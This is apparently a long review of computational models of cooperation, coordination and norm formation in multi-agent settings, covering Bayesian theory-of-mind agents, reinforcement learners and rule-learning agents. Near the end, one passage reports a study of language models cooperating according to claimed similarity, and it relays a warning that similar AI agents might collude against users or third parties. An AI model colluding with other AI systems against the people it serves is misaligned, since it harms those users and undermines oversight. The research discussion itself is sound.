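Stacy and colleagues compared the Imagined We with two other models over 2,000 trials each, counting only trials in which it was best to ask for help. The first interpreted words by considering which ones a sensible speaker would choose, but ignored who could easily reach each item. The second interpreted them by considering only who could reach what. With nine items, the Imagined We scored 71.5% of the points possible with perfect information. The first alternative scored 3.7%, because its signallers usually judged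 asking too risky, and the second scored 19.4%.

The partners can also reason about each other's reasoning, for example by asking how a listener would interpret a speaker who expects to be interpreted. This helped both the Imagined We and the rival model that relied on word choice. But on grids with six items, the Imagined We with the least of this reasoning earned 64% to 78% of the possible points, depending on where a barrier stood, while the rival with the most earned 45% to 50%. Both models did worst when the signaller reasoned deeply and the receiver took words literally, because sophisticated signals are useful only if the receiver shares the reasoning behind them. These simulations show how much a shared perspective could help in conversation, but not how much it helps when people talk.

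### Making one's own intentions easy to read

Agents can also use their movements as signals. An Imagined We hunter interprets its partners' movements but does not try to make its own easy to interpret. *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) includes such signaling in a model of joint action based on active inference. In this theory, an agent constantly predicts what it will observe and chooses actions it expects to bring about the observations it prefers and reduce its uncertainty.

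Two agents start at opposite ends of a maze and succeed if both reach the red button or both reach the blue one. Each begins by treating "both press red" and "both press blue" as equally likely joint goals. As one agent approaches a button, the other becomes more confident that this is the goal. After each round, both also learn whether they succeeded, and they carry their beliefs into the next round. The researchers capped the starting belief in either colour at 0.7 so that the agents always remained somewhat open to change.

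In 100 runs, the agents' beliefs first diverged, as each considered a different colour, and then converged. Within 15 rounds, the pairs were succeeding almost every time. They settled on their first colour by chance but then stuck to it, much as people stick to a convention. When the researchers switched one agent's belief to the other colour partway through, the pair usually agreed again within a few rounds. Agents with weak beliefs tended to follow their partner, whereas agents with strong beliefs kept pursuing their own goal and failed.

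Maisto and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could not infer a partner's goal from its position. These agents could still learn from success and failure, but they kept switching between colours and succeeded far less often. This is a better control than the reward-sharing hunters, because the agents were otherwise the same. It doesn't rule out learning from results, though, since Maisto and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to the feedback might have improved both agreement and success.

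In a second simulation, the leader knows which button is correct and the follower doesn't. The leader can reach either button in three moves through the central corridor, but the first two moves are the same for both, so the follower can't tell which button the leader is heading for until the third. A route around the edge takes five moves but reveals the leader's goal from the start. The leader takes the longer route to help the follower. Experiments have found that people who know the goal similarly exaggerate or alter their movements to help those who don't.

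Both models show how partners can converge on one of several joint goals, but both build in a preference for having one. For example, Maisto and colleagues' agents give zero probability to "you press red and I press blue" when neither knows the correct button. The leader's helpfulness also follows from a scoring rule that favors plans that reduce uncertainty, and need not involve any sense of owing the follower an explanation.

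### A commitment that nobody can break

Tang and colleagues take two ideas from Gilbert: that partners act as if they were a single agent, and that they commit themselves by showing they are ready to commit. In their model, coordinated movement is enough to show this readiness. The model leaves out the obligations that Gilbert says partners then have to each other. Its hunters are ready from the start, cannot quit, and cannot rebuke a partner or release one from the chase.

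Agents in the model look committed because they are confident about the target. In the example with Blue and Yellow, Blue keeps going left because it gives the left stag a probability of 0.94, not because it owes this to Yellow. Suppose Yellow now privately decides to go right and does so at every moment. Whenever Blue steps left, the moves are split and the belief doesn't change. Whenever Blue happens to step right, which at first is about one time in four, the odds shift towards the right stag by a factor of 16. They can't shift back, because Yellow never steps left. Yellow will therefore get its way, and Blue will treat the change as something "we" decided.

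Gilbert would say that Yellow broke the commitment and that Blue was entitled to object. In her example, two walkers still jointly intend to reach the top of the hill after both have privately given up, whereas in the Imagined We a joint intention disappears as soon as the hunters' estimates shift to another target. Zhao describes the "we" the hunters converge on as a social contract, but one stubborn partner can change it alone.

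The hunts with people can't fill this gap either, because the students couldn't tell each other off and had no private reward to tempt them away. Researchers could offer one hunter a smaller animal that it can catch alone and see whether it stays with the team, as three-year-olds keep working until their partner has been rewarded too. They could also let the hunters talk and see whether those who leave a chase excuse themselves and those left behind complain.

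## Deciding whom to cooperate with

The hunters in the Imagined We never judge whether their teammates deserve help. In most groups people have to make this judgement, because some partners return favours and others only take them. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that can do so in games it has never played before. It values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other player values others' payoffs in the same way.

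### Caring in proportion to belief

The Reciprocator's utility is

U_i = R_i + Σ B_ij R_j

where R_i is its own payoff and the sum runs over the other players. B_ij is its belief, between 0 and 1, that player j has this same utility function. At 1, j's payoff counts as much as its own, and at 0 it doesn't count at all. The agent picks the action with the highest utility, but with probability ε it does something else by accident. Others see what it did and not what it meant to do.

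The definition is circular, since a Reciprocator is an agent that values Reciprocators. The program gets round this by treating "Reciprocator" as one label on a fixed list of types. In the main simulations the list has two others: a Selfish player, who values only its own payoff, and an Altruist, who always counts everyone's payoff in full. A Reciprocator starts with a belief of 0.5 that a stranger is of its own type and splits the rest equally among the other types. After each action it applies Bayes' rule:

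new B_ij(type) ∝ P(action | type, j's beliefs about i) × old B_ij(type)

The action that a player of that type would choose has probability 1 − ε, and each alternative has probability ε divided by the number of available actions.

In the give-or-keep game, a donor can give up 1 point so that a partner gets 3. A Reciprocator values giving at −1 + 3B and keeping at 0, so it gives if B is above one third. The table shows how Bob, a Reciprocator, forms a view of Alice, with ε = 0.025.

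| What has happened | Alice is a Reciprocator | An Altruist | Selfish | Bob's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | Give |
| Alice gives | 0.664 | 0.332 | 0.004 | Give |
| Alice keeps | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.963 | Keep |
| Bob keeps, then Alice keeps | 0.664 | 0.004 | 0.332 | Give |
| Bob keeps, then Alice gives | 0.025 | 0.963 | 0.012 | Keep |

If Alice keeps rather than gives on her first move, Bob becomes much less confident that she is a Reciprocator and stops giving. In the last two rows, Bob has already kept by accident. A Reciprocator in Alice's position would now think Bob selfish and keep too, so keeping no longer makes Bob doubt that she is one. If she gives anyway, Bob concludes that she is an Altruist and stops helping her.

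Two Reciprocators can recover from Bob's accident. He still thinks Alice is probably a Reciprocator, so he gives on his next turn. This raises her belief that he is one from 0.025 to 0.5, and she gives too. Accidents do less damage later in a relationship. If Alice gives on her first turn and keeps by accident on her second, Bob's belief drops only to 0.5 and he continues to give. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the weight people put on first impressions.

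### Common knowledge instead of a regress

When Alice keeps, Bob can interpret her choice correctly only if he knows what she believes about him. That depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Level-K planning stops this regress at a fixed depth. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that such approximations produce unstable beliefs and that the number of models an agent has to maintain grows exponentially.

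The Reciprocator assumes that two players have common knowledge of whatever they both witnessed. Bob works out what an outsider who saw only those events would believe, and assumes Alice believes the same. The shared events are the same from either player's side, so Bob can use this one set of beliefs for what Alice believes, what she thinks he believes, and so on. After his accident, Bob knows that he meant to give but the imagined outsider doesn't, so Bob can predict that Alice will hold back from cooperating.

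A Reciprocator needs only one set of shared beliefs if everyone sees everything. If some events are visible to only some players, it may need a separate set for every combination of observers, which could mean 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets in a group of ten.

People seem to reason about what others think of their motives. *Recursive Mind Reading Is Adapted to Reputation Management* (2025) found, in an economic game with 87 participants, that people changed their strategy depending on whether observers could tell they were acting for the sake of reputation. The finding doesn't show whether people use a shortcut like the Reciprocator's or work through each level of mind reading in turn.

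### Evolution in games that never repeat

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in a Game Generator, a program that creates a new decision each time. One player can give up points to benefit another, or do nothing. The giver loses 1 point on average and sometimes none, and the receiver gains the amount the giver lost plus a bonus that averages 5 points. When the loss is 1 and the bonus is 5, a Reciprocator gives if its belief is above one sixth. The options come in random order without labels, so tit-for-tat can't play.

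The simulated population has ten players. At each step, a randomly chosen player copies another player's type, favoring types that have earned more, or very occasionally switches to a random type. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues calculate how common each type is in the long run.

When pairs interact in private, Selfish players win if each pair meets only once or twice. With three or more rounds per pair, Reciprocators become the most common type. With nine rounds, they beat Selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions are accidents. Reciprocators also beat a type that dislikes inequality and tries to keep its total payoff equal to its partner's.

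In another set of simulations, no two players met more than once, but other players could observe their interactions. Selfish players won when observation was rare, and Reciprocators won when it was common. Observation also makes Altruists easier to identify, because they help players whom everyone knows to be selfish. Suppose Carol sees Bob refuse to help Dan, a known cheat. Using the numbers in the table, her belief that Bob is a Reciprocator rises from 0.5 to 0.66. If Bob had helped Dan, her belief would have fallen to 0.025. Reciprocators therefore withhold help from cheats and from those who help cheats.

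When players observe one another, cooperation survives even if more than 20% of actions are accidents, but Selfish players take over once observers misperceive 7.5% of actions. Players treat what they observe as common knowledge, a shortcut that works only if they all see the same thing. An accident looks the same to everyone, so their beliefs stay aligned. But if Carol alone mistakes Bob's gift for a refusal, she turns against him and assumes that everyone saw what she saw. Her later refusal to help Bob then looks selfish to the others.

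The researchers wrote the complete utility function that spreads in these simulations. Reciprocators learn who deserves help, but not the rule for deciding this. They also start with a full list of the types of agent they might meet. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that the results hold for different starting beliefs, and they suggest that future agents could discover the types.

The Selfish type is also an easy rival, because it takes what it can in each round and ignores the future. A selfish player who knew how many rounds were left could give until the last one and then keep, since giving would no longer benefit it. A Reciprocator would mistake it for another Reciprocator until then. This counts against Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' argument that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, because this player fakes it in every round but the last.

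### Against tit-for-tat and its relatives

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has labelled moves, so the Reciprocator could play against the classic strategies there. Most of these respond only to the previous round. Tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver all start by cooperating. Tit-for-tat then copies its partner's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own last move if its partner cooperated and changes it if its partner defected. Forgiver defects only if it has just cooperated with a partner who defected.

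How well a strategy copes with accidents depends on whether players move at the same time or in turn. The table shows what happens when two players use the same strategy and one of them defects by accident, with no other accidents.

| Strategy | Players move at the same time | Players move in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting | Both defect from then on |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Both defect once, then cooperate again | They cooperate on one move in three |
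| Forgiver | They take turns defecting | Each defects once, then both cooperate again |

The simulations support this. Without the Reciprocator, win-stay-lose-shift did best among the cooperative strategies when players moved at the same time, and Forgiver did best when they took turns, but unconditional defectors dominated unless accidents were rare and the benefits of cooperation were high. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added the Reciprocator and kept the same settings, it became the most common type under most conditions in both versions of the game. Cooperation among the classic strategies broke down when more than 10% of actions were accidents, whereas the Reciprocator tolerated two to three times as many. It remained the most common type in cooperative populations when it competed with every deterministic strategy based only on the previous round.

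The Reciprocator had an advantage over its rivals because its list of types included each of them. It could predict exactly what tit-for-tat would do next, while tit-for-tat had no model of the Reciprocator. The simulations also deducted no points for keeping track of beliefs. If they had deducted a fraction of a point per round, simpler strategies would have survived under more conditions.

Inferring a partner's strategy is not enough by itself to beat tit-for-tat. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studies a player that estimates how often its partner cooperates after each kind of move and then adopts that strategy itself. It does not infer what the partner values. The players' choices also determine whether a shared resource is rich or depleted. This Bayesian player raised cooperation and came to dominate,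 but only when ordinary tit-for-tat was absent. When two Bayesian players meet, their beliefs never settle, because neither has a fixed strategy for the other to discover.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the benefits of cooperation may have driven the evolution of theory of mind. But in the model in *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), cooperation favoured players who reasoned through fewer levels of beliefs about beliefs. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) simulated the centipede game, in which players take turns to either end the game or let the stakes grow. Limited reasoning flourished there if players sometimes made mistakes. These results need not contradict the 2025 simulations, because the common-knowledge shortcut lets the Reciprocator get the benefit of many levels of reasoning without working through them.

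### Inferring who is on whose team

The Reciprocator judges players one at a time, but in a larger group, two players may cooperate to compete with a third. Three players can divide into teams in five ways: all together, all separate, or any pair against the third. Ten players can do so in 115,975 ways. Shum and colleagues built a model that infers these alliances from how players move.

Their model treats each team as a group-agent and lets group-agents compete. Suppose A expects B and C to gang up. The model works out A's plan in three steps:

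1. It gives A a simple starting policy, such as heading for the nearest prey.
2. It treats that policy as a fixed part of the environment. This leaves a game for B and C, and a group-agent plans for both of them.
3. It treats the plans of B and C as fixed and finds A's best response.

Level-K planning uses only the best-response step, and pure cooperation uses only the group-agent. The model combines the two, so it can also represent a player who pretends to join a team and then betrays it. An observer uses inverse planning to infer the arrangement from the players' moves, just as the 2016 planner infers a single partner's mode.

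Shum and colleagues compared the model with 37 people who watched nine short hunting scenes. Each scene had three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it. A stag was worth 20 points, split among the hunters who caught it, but at least two had to enter its square at the same moment. Two hunters would get 10 points each, and three would get 6.7 each. At three moments in each scene, participants rated how likely each pair was to be cooperating.

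Shum and colleagues report that the model's inferences correlated with people's average ratings at 0.90. A version that considered only the most likely arrangement reached 0.86. One step was often enough to reveal a team, and both people's judgements and the model's inferences changed quickly. In one scene, A seemed to be following B towards a stag but then turned back for a hare, and this reversal alone changed people's judgements. People's judgements were generally less certain than the model's inferences. In one scene, people were quicker than the model to see two hunters as a team, and the model came closer to their ratings when it started with a higher probability of cooperation.

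Participants also predicted the hunters' next moves. The model's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.74, compared with 0.38 for level-K planning. Level-K is a weak baseline in this game because a hunter who plans alone can't catch a stag and will go for a hare, and a hunter who expects this will go for a hare too. The comparison therefore shows that people expect some hunters to work together, but it doesn't show that they imagine a group-agent.

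A simpler cue might explain the ratings. Hunters on a team have to converge on the same stag, so an observer could just check whether two of them are closing in on one animal. Shum and colleagues varied the layouts to make such shortcuts less likely to work, but did not test this one. They propose scenes in which teammates work far apart, for example by opening doors for each other.

### Whom to help and how to help

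The two models solve different halves of the problem. The Reciprocator makes a strategic choice about whom to help, but its options are given as payoffs, such as giving up 1 so that another player gets 3, so it never has to find a route or time a step. It doesn't have to coordinate either, because only one player decides at a time in the Game Generator. If two Reciprocators were certain of each other, each would value the sum of their payoffs, as an equally weighted group-agent does. But they would still choose separately, and in Hi-Lo, like two altruists, neither could work out which option to choose without knowing what the other would do. So the Reciprocator's concern for its partner is not a joint intention in the sense of team reasoning.

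Shum and colleagues' model connects alliances to low-level actions, but it is limited to observation and assumes the teams are already settled. They acknowledge that it does not easily capture social norms or punishment, and they leave the question of how agents might choose teammates to future work. *Too many cooks* partly addresses this question with agents that infer their partners' hidden intentions while acting, so they can decide whether to work on the same task or divide the work.

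The two approaches could be combined by letting the Reciprocator's belief about a partner set how much the partner's points count when a group-agent plans a route. Each step on the grid would then be evidence about whom a player cares for, and the resulting belief would influence the next step.

### The cost of favouring one's own kind

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a "parochial cooperator" because it values only players it recognises as its own type. The kindest players lose most from this. In the last row of the table, Alice gives to Bob after he has let her down, and his belief that she is a Reciprocator falls to 0.025. He would now help her only if she stood to gain about 40 times what he gave up, although she would go on helping him.

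A partner who cooperates on some other principle fares no better once the Reciprocator has identified that principle. The inequality-averse players in the simulations, for example, also cared about others, but by a different rule. This resembles the normative disagreement that Stastny and colleagues found among agents with different ideas of fairness. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues intend the Reciprocator to compare only how players value each other's welfare, not their tastes in food or humour. They note that an agent that also required shared tastes might produce in-groups or polarisation.

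Judging players by their behaviour protects the Reciprocator from false badges. Suppose a selfish player wears a badge that raises Bob's initial belief to 0.9. One refusal to give lowers that belief to 0.19, and Bob stops giving.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) places the Reciprocator among several routes to cooperation through similarity. In another, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. Suppose two such agents play give-or-keep at the same time, and each expects the other to copy any change of plan with probability b. If both give, each gets 2 points. An agent that switches to keeping gets 3 if the partner doesn't follow and 0 if it does, so switching gives an expected 3(1 − b) points. This is more than 2 only if b is below one third, the same threshold as the Reciprocator's. If the partner has no choice to make, the Reciprocator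 still gives because it cares about the partner, while the other agent gains nothing by giving.

Language models seem closer to the second kind. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and seldom the total for both players. They were also easier to fool than the Reciprocator. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when told that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls.

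Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties. The Reciprocator's utility function would not prevent this, because it gives almost no weight to the payoffs of anyone the Reciprocator takes for another type. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues hope that the Reciprocator's principles will help build AI that cooperates with people, but an AI system with exactly this utility function would give weight to a person's payoffs only to the extent that it believed the person was also a Reciprocator.

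## Learners that form norms without planning as a group

The Reciprocator has no group plan, but its designers gave it a concern for certain partners. Many agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning have neither a group plan nor a concern for others. Each tries out actions, repeats those that earn it reward and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. If norms form among agents like these, norms don't require anyone to plan as a "we".

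### Conventions and cooperation as learned habits

Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, had agents learn one game by playing it repeatedly with other members of their society. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, distinguish this from learning against a single opponent. Suppose agents meet head-on and score 1 point only if both keep to the same side. If 60% of the population keeps right, keeping right earns 0.6 points on average and keeping left earns 0.4. Every learner therefore drifts towards keeping right, whoever it has met so far, and the 60% grows. The whole population ends up sharing a convention, although no agent models any other.

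Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, apply this approach to games where agents must also learn how to carry out a strategy. They argue that cooperativeness is a property of a whole policy, not of any single action. To find out whether a game is a dilemma, they train some agents in conditions that make them peaceful and others in conditions that make them aggressive. They then match the trained agents against each other and record the average scores. This gives a payoff table like the one at the start of the report, except that each row stands for a learned policy.

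Their agents use Q-learning. An agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state, and after every step it moves that estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α [ reward + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

With a learning rate α = 0.1 and a discount factor γ = 0.9, an agent that valued a move at 5, earned 1 point from it and reached a state worth 6 would raise its estimate to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 6) = 5.14. The agent doesn't know the rules of the game and doesn't try to work out what its partner intends.

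In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. Either can fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears for a while and leaves the apples to the other. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and they earn more if both are nearby when one of them catches it. The gatherers became aggressive when apples were scarce and stayed fairly peaceful when there were plenty. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. They either met first and hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other.

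Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so a payoff table would not distinguish them. But larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that a larger network makes harder policies easier to learn. Aggression is the harder policy in Gathering because hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and cooperation is the harder policy in Wolfpack because coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone. They conclude that agents often learn whether to cooperate at the same time as they learn how.

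Not all of these habits are norms. The wolves' habits depend on a partner, but Leibo and colleagues note that a peaceful gatherer can largely ignore what the other player does, so its behaviour is more like wearing a coat in winter than following a convention.

Habits that depend on a partner may also work only with that partner. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, using the same algorithm as the reward-sharing hunters. The agents settled into roles. In one training run, the third agent took the third landmark in 99% of successful episodes. The researchers then paired it with two partners that always went to fixed landmarks. The group succeeded in 78% of episodes when the partners left the third landmark free, but in only 2% to 5% when they left a different one free.

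These agents had still learned something about each other. In one variant, Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the agents' positions in every episode so that fixed roles could not form. From an agent's internal activity, they could predict which landmark a partner would end up at with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% by guessing. The shuffled agents also did about as well with the unfamiliar partners as with each other.

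### Reading goals and planning alone

Researchers have since built models of other players into the learner. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent called HOP that separates goals from moves, and cites the 2016 planner as part of its inspiration. HOP infers each co-player's goal, such as catching a stag or a hare, and a neural network predicts how a player with that goal would move. HOP then draws a goal for every co-player according to its beliefs and searches through possible continuations for its own best move. It repeats this with new draws and averages the results. Unlike the 2016 planner, HOP has no cooperative mode and joins a hunt only if it expects to gain from it.

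HOP updates its beliefs during each game as it watches the others move. It also carries beliefs over to the next game:

new starting belief in a goal = α × old starting belief + (1 − α) × (1 if the player pursued that goal last time, otherwise 0)

In the tests with unfamiliar partners, α was 0.95. If HOP begins 90% sure that a player hunts stags and that player always hunts hares, its starting belief falls to 54% after ten games and 32% after twenty. The updates within each game correct the error sooner.

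Huang and colleagues tested HOP in three games for four players. In two of them, catching a stag takes at least two hunters, who split 10 points, while a lone hunter can catch a hare for 1 point. In the third, clearing a snowdrift gives every player 6 points, and the players who clear it lose 4 points between them. One HOP agent joined three partners of another type, and the researchers scored it after it had adjusted to them briefly. A score of 1 means that it did as well as an agent that had trained at length with those partners, and 0 is the worst result among the rival algorithms and a random player. The last two columns of the table show the results with partners who never hunt stags or clear snow.

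| Game | Partner types with which HOP did best, allowing for error | HOP with uncooperative partners | Best rival with uncooperative partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stag | 5 of 6 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Two stags | 6 of 6 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Snowdrifts | 5 of 6 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The rival that scored 1.00 was an ordinary self-interested learner that had mainly learned to hunt hares, so it did not need to adjust. HOP had learned to hunt stags and had to learn to stop relying on the other players to cooperate. HOP's 0.36 was the highest score in the two-stag game, but it was far below what an agent could achieve with longer experience.

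Huang and colleagues also describe a game between HOP agents that looks like teamwork. Three players stood two steps from a stag, while the fourth was alone in the opposite corner, next to a hare. The three could have hunted the nearby stag together for 10/3 points each. Instead, one of them crossed the grid to join the fourth, who had not caught the hare. Each pair caught a stag, and all four players earned 5 points.

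Self-interest is enough to explain this. If the fourth player waits with probability p, and the walker gets nothing otherwise, crossing the grid is worth an average of 5p points to the walker. This is more than the 10/3 points from a three-way hunt when p is above two thirds. The fourth player gives up a hare worth 1 point, and so gains by waiting if the chance of help is above one fifth. A group-agent would have chosen the same moves, because two pairs earn 20 points, whereas a three-way hunt and a hare earn 11. Their behaviour therefore fits both explanations, and we know only from HOP's design that there was no joint plan. Huang and colleagues illustrate a single episode, under slightly modified rules, and don't report how often such episodes occurred.

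In another episode, one player was entitled to three times as much of any stag as each of the others. The two disadvantaged players moved back and forth to mislead the third, got away and hunted together. They earned 5 points each, instead of the 2.5 that either would have earned by hunting with the advantaged player. Even to form this alliance, each only had to predict the other's goal. But researchers have to define the possible goals for each game, and HOP does not account for what other players think about its own goals.

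### Agents that stop reconsidering

HOP replans at every step. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, May 2026), a study with the same lead author, examines whether groups do better when agents stop replanning. It defines "will" as pursuing a target regardless of changes in costs and benefits. An agent with will takes whichever step brings it closest to its target. The other agents in the study keep inferring what everyone is chasing and recalculating which prey is worth most.

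The researchers first added agents that always chased stags to groups of agents that kept replanning. The effect depended on how many hunters a stag required:

| Hunters required | Effect of adding committed stag hunters |
|---|---|
| 2 | The group earned less |
| 3 or 4 | A few helped, but too many did harm |
| 5 or 6 | The more there were, the more the group earned |
| 7 or more | A few made no difference, and only a larger number helped |

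Groups also needed more committed hunters in 10-step games than in 50-step games. Huang and colleagues suggest that replanners need time to see where the committed hunters are going and join them.

In a later experiment, agents chose their own targets. Catching a stag took four hunters, and a hare was worth 1 point. When each hunter's share of a stag was 50 points, groups whose agents planned once and never reconsidered scored 0.782 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.716 for groups that replanned at every step. When the share was 10 points, the groups that replanned did better, scoring 0.607 compared with 0.510.

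Huang and colleagues explain the advantage by arguing that agents who stop replanning become predictable, which makes it easier for others to coordinate with them. They did not measure predictability, and their explanation fits the first experiment better than the second. If every agent plans only at the start, as the group scores suggest, none uses what it sees afterwards, so none can benefit from the others being predictable. The advantage may instead come from not giving up too soon. Huang and colleagues also say that constant replanning makes agents oversensitive to noise and leads them to abandon joint goals.

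Will resembles the persistence in Bratman's account, but it doesn't depend on the partner. Bratman's travellers each keep their intention if and only if the other does, whereas a willed hunter goes on waiting beside a stag when nobody is coming. At most levels of difficulty, the strongest-willed agents earned less than the weakest-willed. In the study's mathematical model of the prisoner's dilemma, willed cooperators keep cooperating, but everyone else defects and exploits them.

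### Assuming that there are rules to learn

The agents so far predict what others will do, but they have no concept of a rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, give agents this concept and let them work out which rules apply. Markov game is another name for a stochastic game. In a norm-augmented Markov game, each agent also has beliefs about which rules nearly everyone follows. Breaking a rule reduces the agent's own reward in proportion to its belief that the rule exists:

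R′ = R − Σ P(rule) × C(rule)

The sum is over the rules the agent has broken, and C is the penalty it assigns to breaking each one. The agents otherwise pursue their own interests.

The agents live on a grid with apple orchards, marked territories and a river that gradually gets dirty. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and the river is clean. A prohibition forbids an action with a certain effect, such as stepping onto an apple in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a result and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, agents who look like cleaners must clean it within 20 steps. An agent normally plans to collect apples without breaking prohibitions, but when an obligation is triggered, it plans to achieve the required result instead.

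To learn the rules, an agent assumes that everyone else already knows them. For each of 68 possible rules, it then compares how likely the others' moves would be with the rule and without it. For example, a player beside an apple on someone else's land can take it or walk on. In the study, a player gains 1 point for an apple, loses 0.01 for a step and loses 1 for breaking a prohibition. If later events are ignored and no rule forbids taking the apple, taking it is worth 0.99 and walking on is worth −0.01. A player who chooses by softmax with β = 1 then walks on with probability 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27. With the rule, both options are worth −0.01, so the player walks on with probability 0.5. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies the learner's odds that the rule exists by 0.5 / 0.27, or about 1.86.

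| What the observer has seen | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.05 |
| 1 apple left alone | 0.09 |
| 5 apples left alone | 0.54 |
| 10 apples left alone | 0.96 |
| 10 left alone, then 1 taken | 0.947 |

In the study's main learning experiment, agents obey a rule once their belief in it reaches 0.95. After the tenth apple, the observer would stop taking such apples too, and its restraint would become evidence for the next newcomer, which is how the rules sustain themselves. The process also works in reverse. In the last row, a single apple taken would bring the observer back below the threshold.

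In the experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five rules. Within 300 steps, it had learned 83% of the rules on average. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, so it also believed in roughly nine false ones. Some were near-duplicates of real rules. Others arose because certain situations never happened to occur. For instance, because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, newcomers concluded that nobody may move when it is more than 55% dirty. Newcomers also tended to miss the farmers' obligation to pay the cleaners, because farmers had to run after a cleaner to pay and often failed.

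Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then replaced agents after a fixed lifespan. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a newcomer often had just one agent to learn it from. The agents in this experiment also chose at random, every ten steps, which of their uncertain rules to follow, and often dropped an obligation halfway through.

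Rules also emerged among three learners who started with none. The agents followed rules they were unsure of, and each took the others' behaviour as evidence for those rules, until all three were confident of the same ones. Many of these rules were useless, such as one that forbade agents to move while facing east, which emerged in nearly half the runs. No agent punished another in these experiments, so agents kept to such rules only because their designers had given them an aversion to breaking rules.

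These agents fit the first section's definition of a norm almost exactly, since each follows the rules and expects the others to follow them. Their assumption that everyone shares the same rules links them to agents that plan as "we", because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan took it from models of joint intentionality, including the Imagined We. But here the agents share constraints rather than a goal, and each plans only its own moves.

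### Learning what the group punishes

In other work, agents penalize each other for breaking norms. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents can zap each other with a beam. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts deducts 10 points and removes the agent from the game for 25 steps. Every agent learns about every zap and every occasion when someone could have zapped but didn't, which counts as approval.

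Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agent gets a small bonus for zapping when the classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 50% or more, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for zapping when the estimate is lower. The designers give the agents a motive to punish as the group does, but don't specify what to punish.

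In one of their two games, agents eat and plant berries of three colours. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if the group plants a single colour. But planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and the agents disagree about which colour is best. Half get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get the same bonus from green. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, so others can recognise free riders.

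Groups with the classifier more often settled on one colour and earned more than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting what they lost from being punished. They zapped about as much as ordinary learners in the berry game and more in the other game, in which agents had to agree on which kind of pollution to clean up. In the berry game, they increasingly directed their zaps at free riders and agents who planted the wrong colour.

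Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If many agents happen to plant blue early and zap those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to approve of blue, and the punishments keep it in place. If an ordinary berry is worth 1 point, an all-red or all-green field averages 1.5 points per berry and an all-blue field only 1. A group-agent that weighted its members equally would therefore never choose blue.

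To make the norm last, Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell again. One possible reason is that once nobody breaks the norm, nobody is punished for breaking it, so the classifiers get no new examples and may stop labelling the behaviour as wrong. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with public records.

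### Algorithms that punish price cuts

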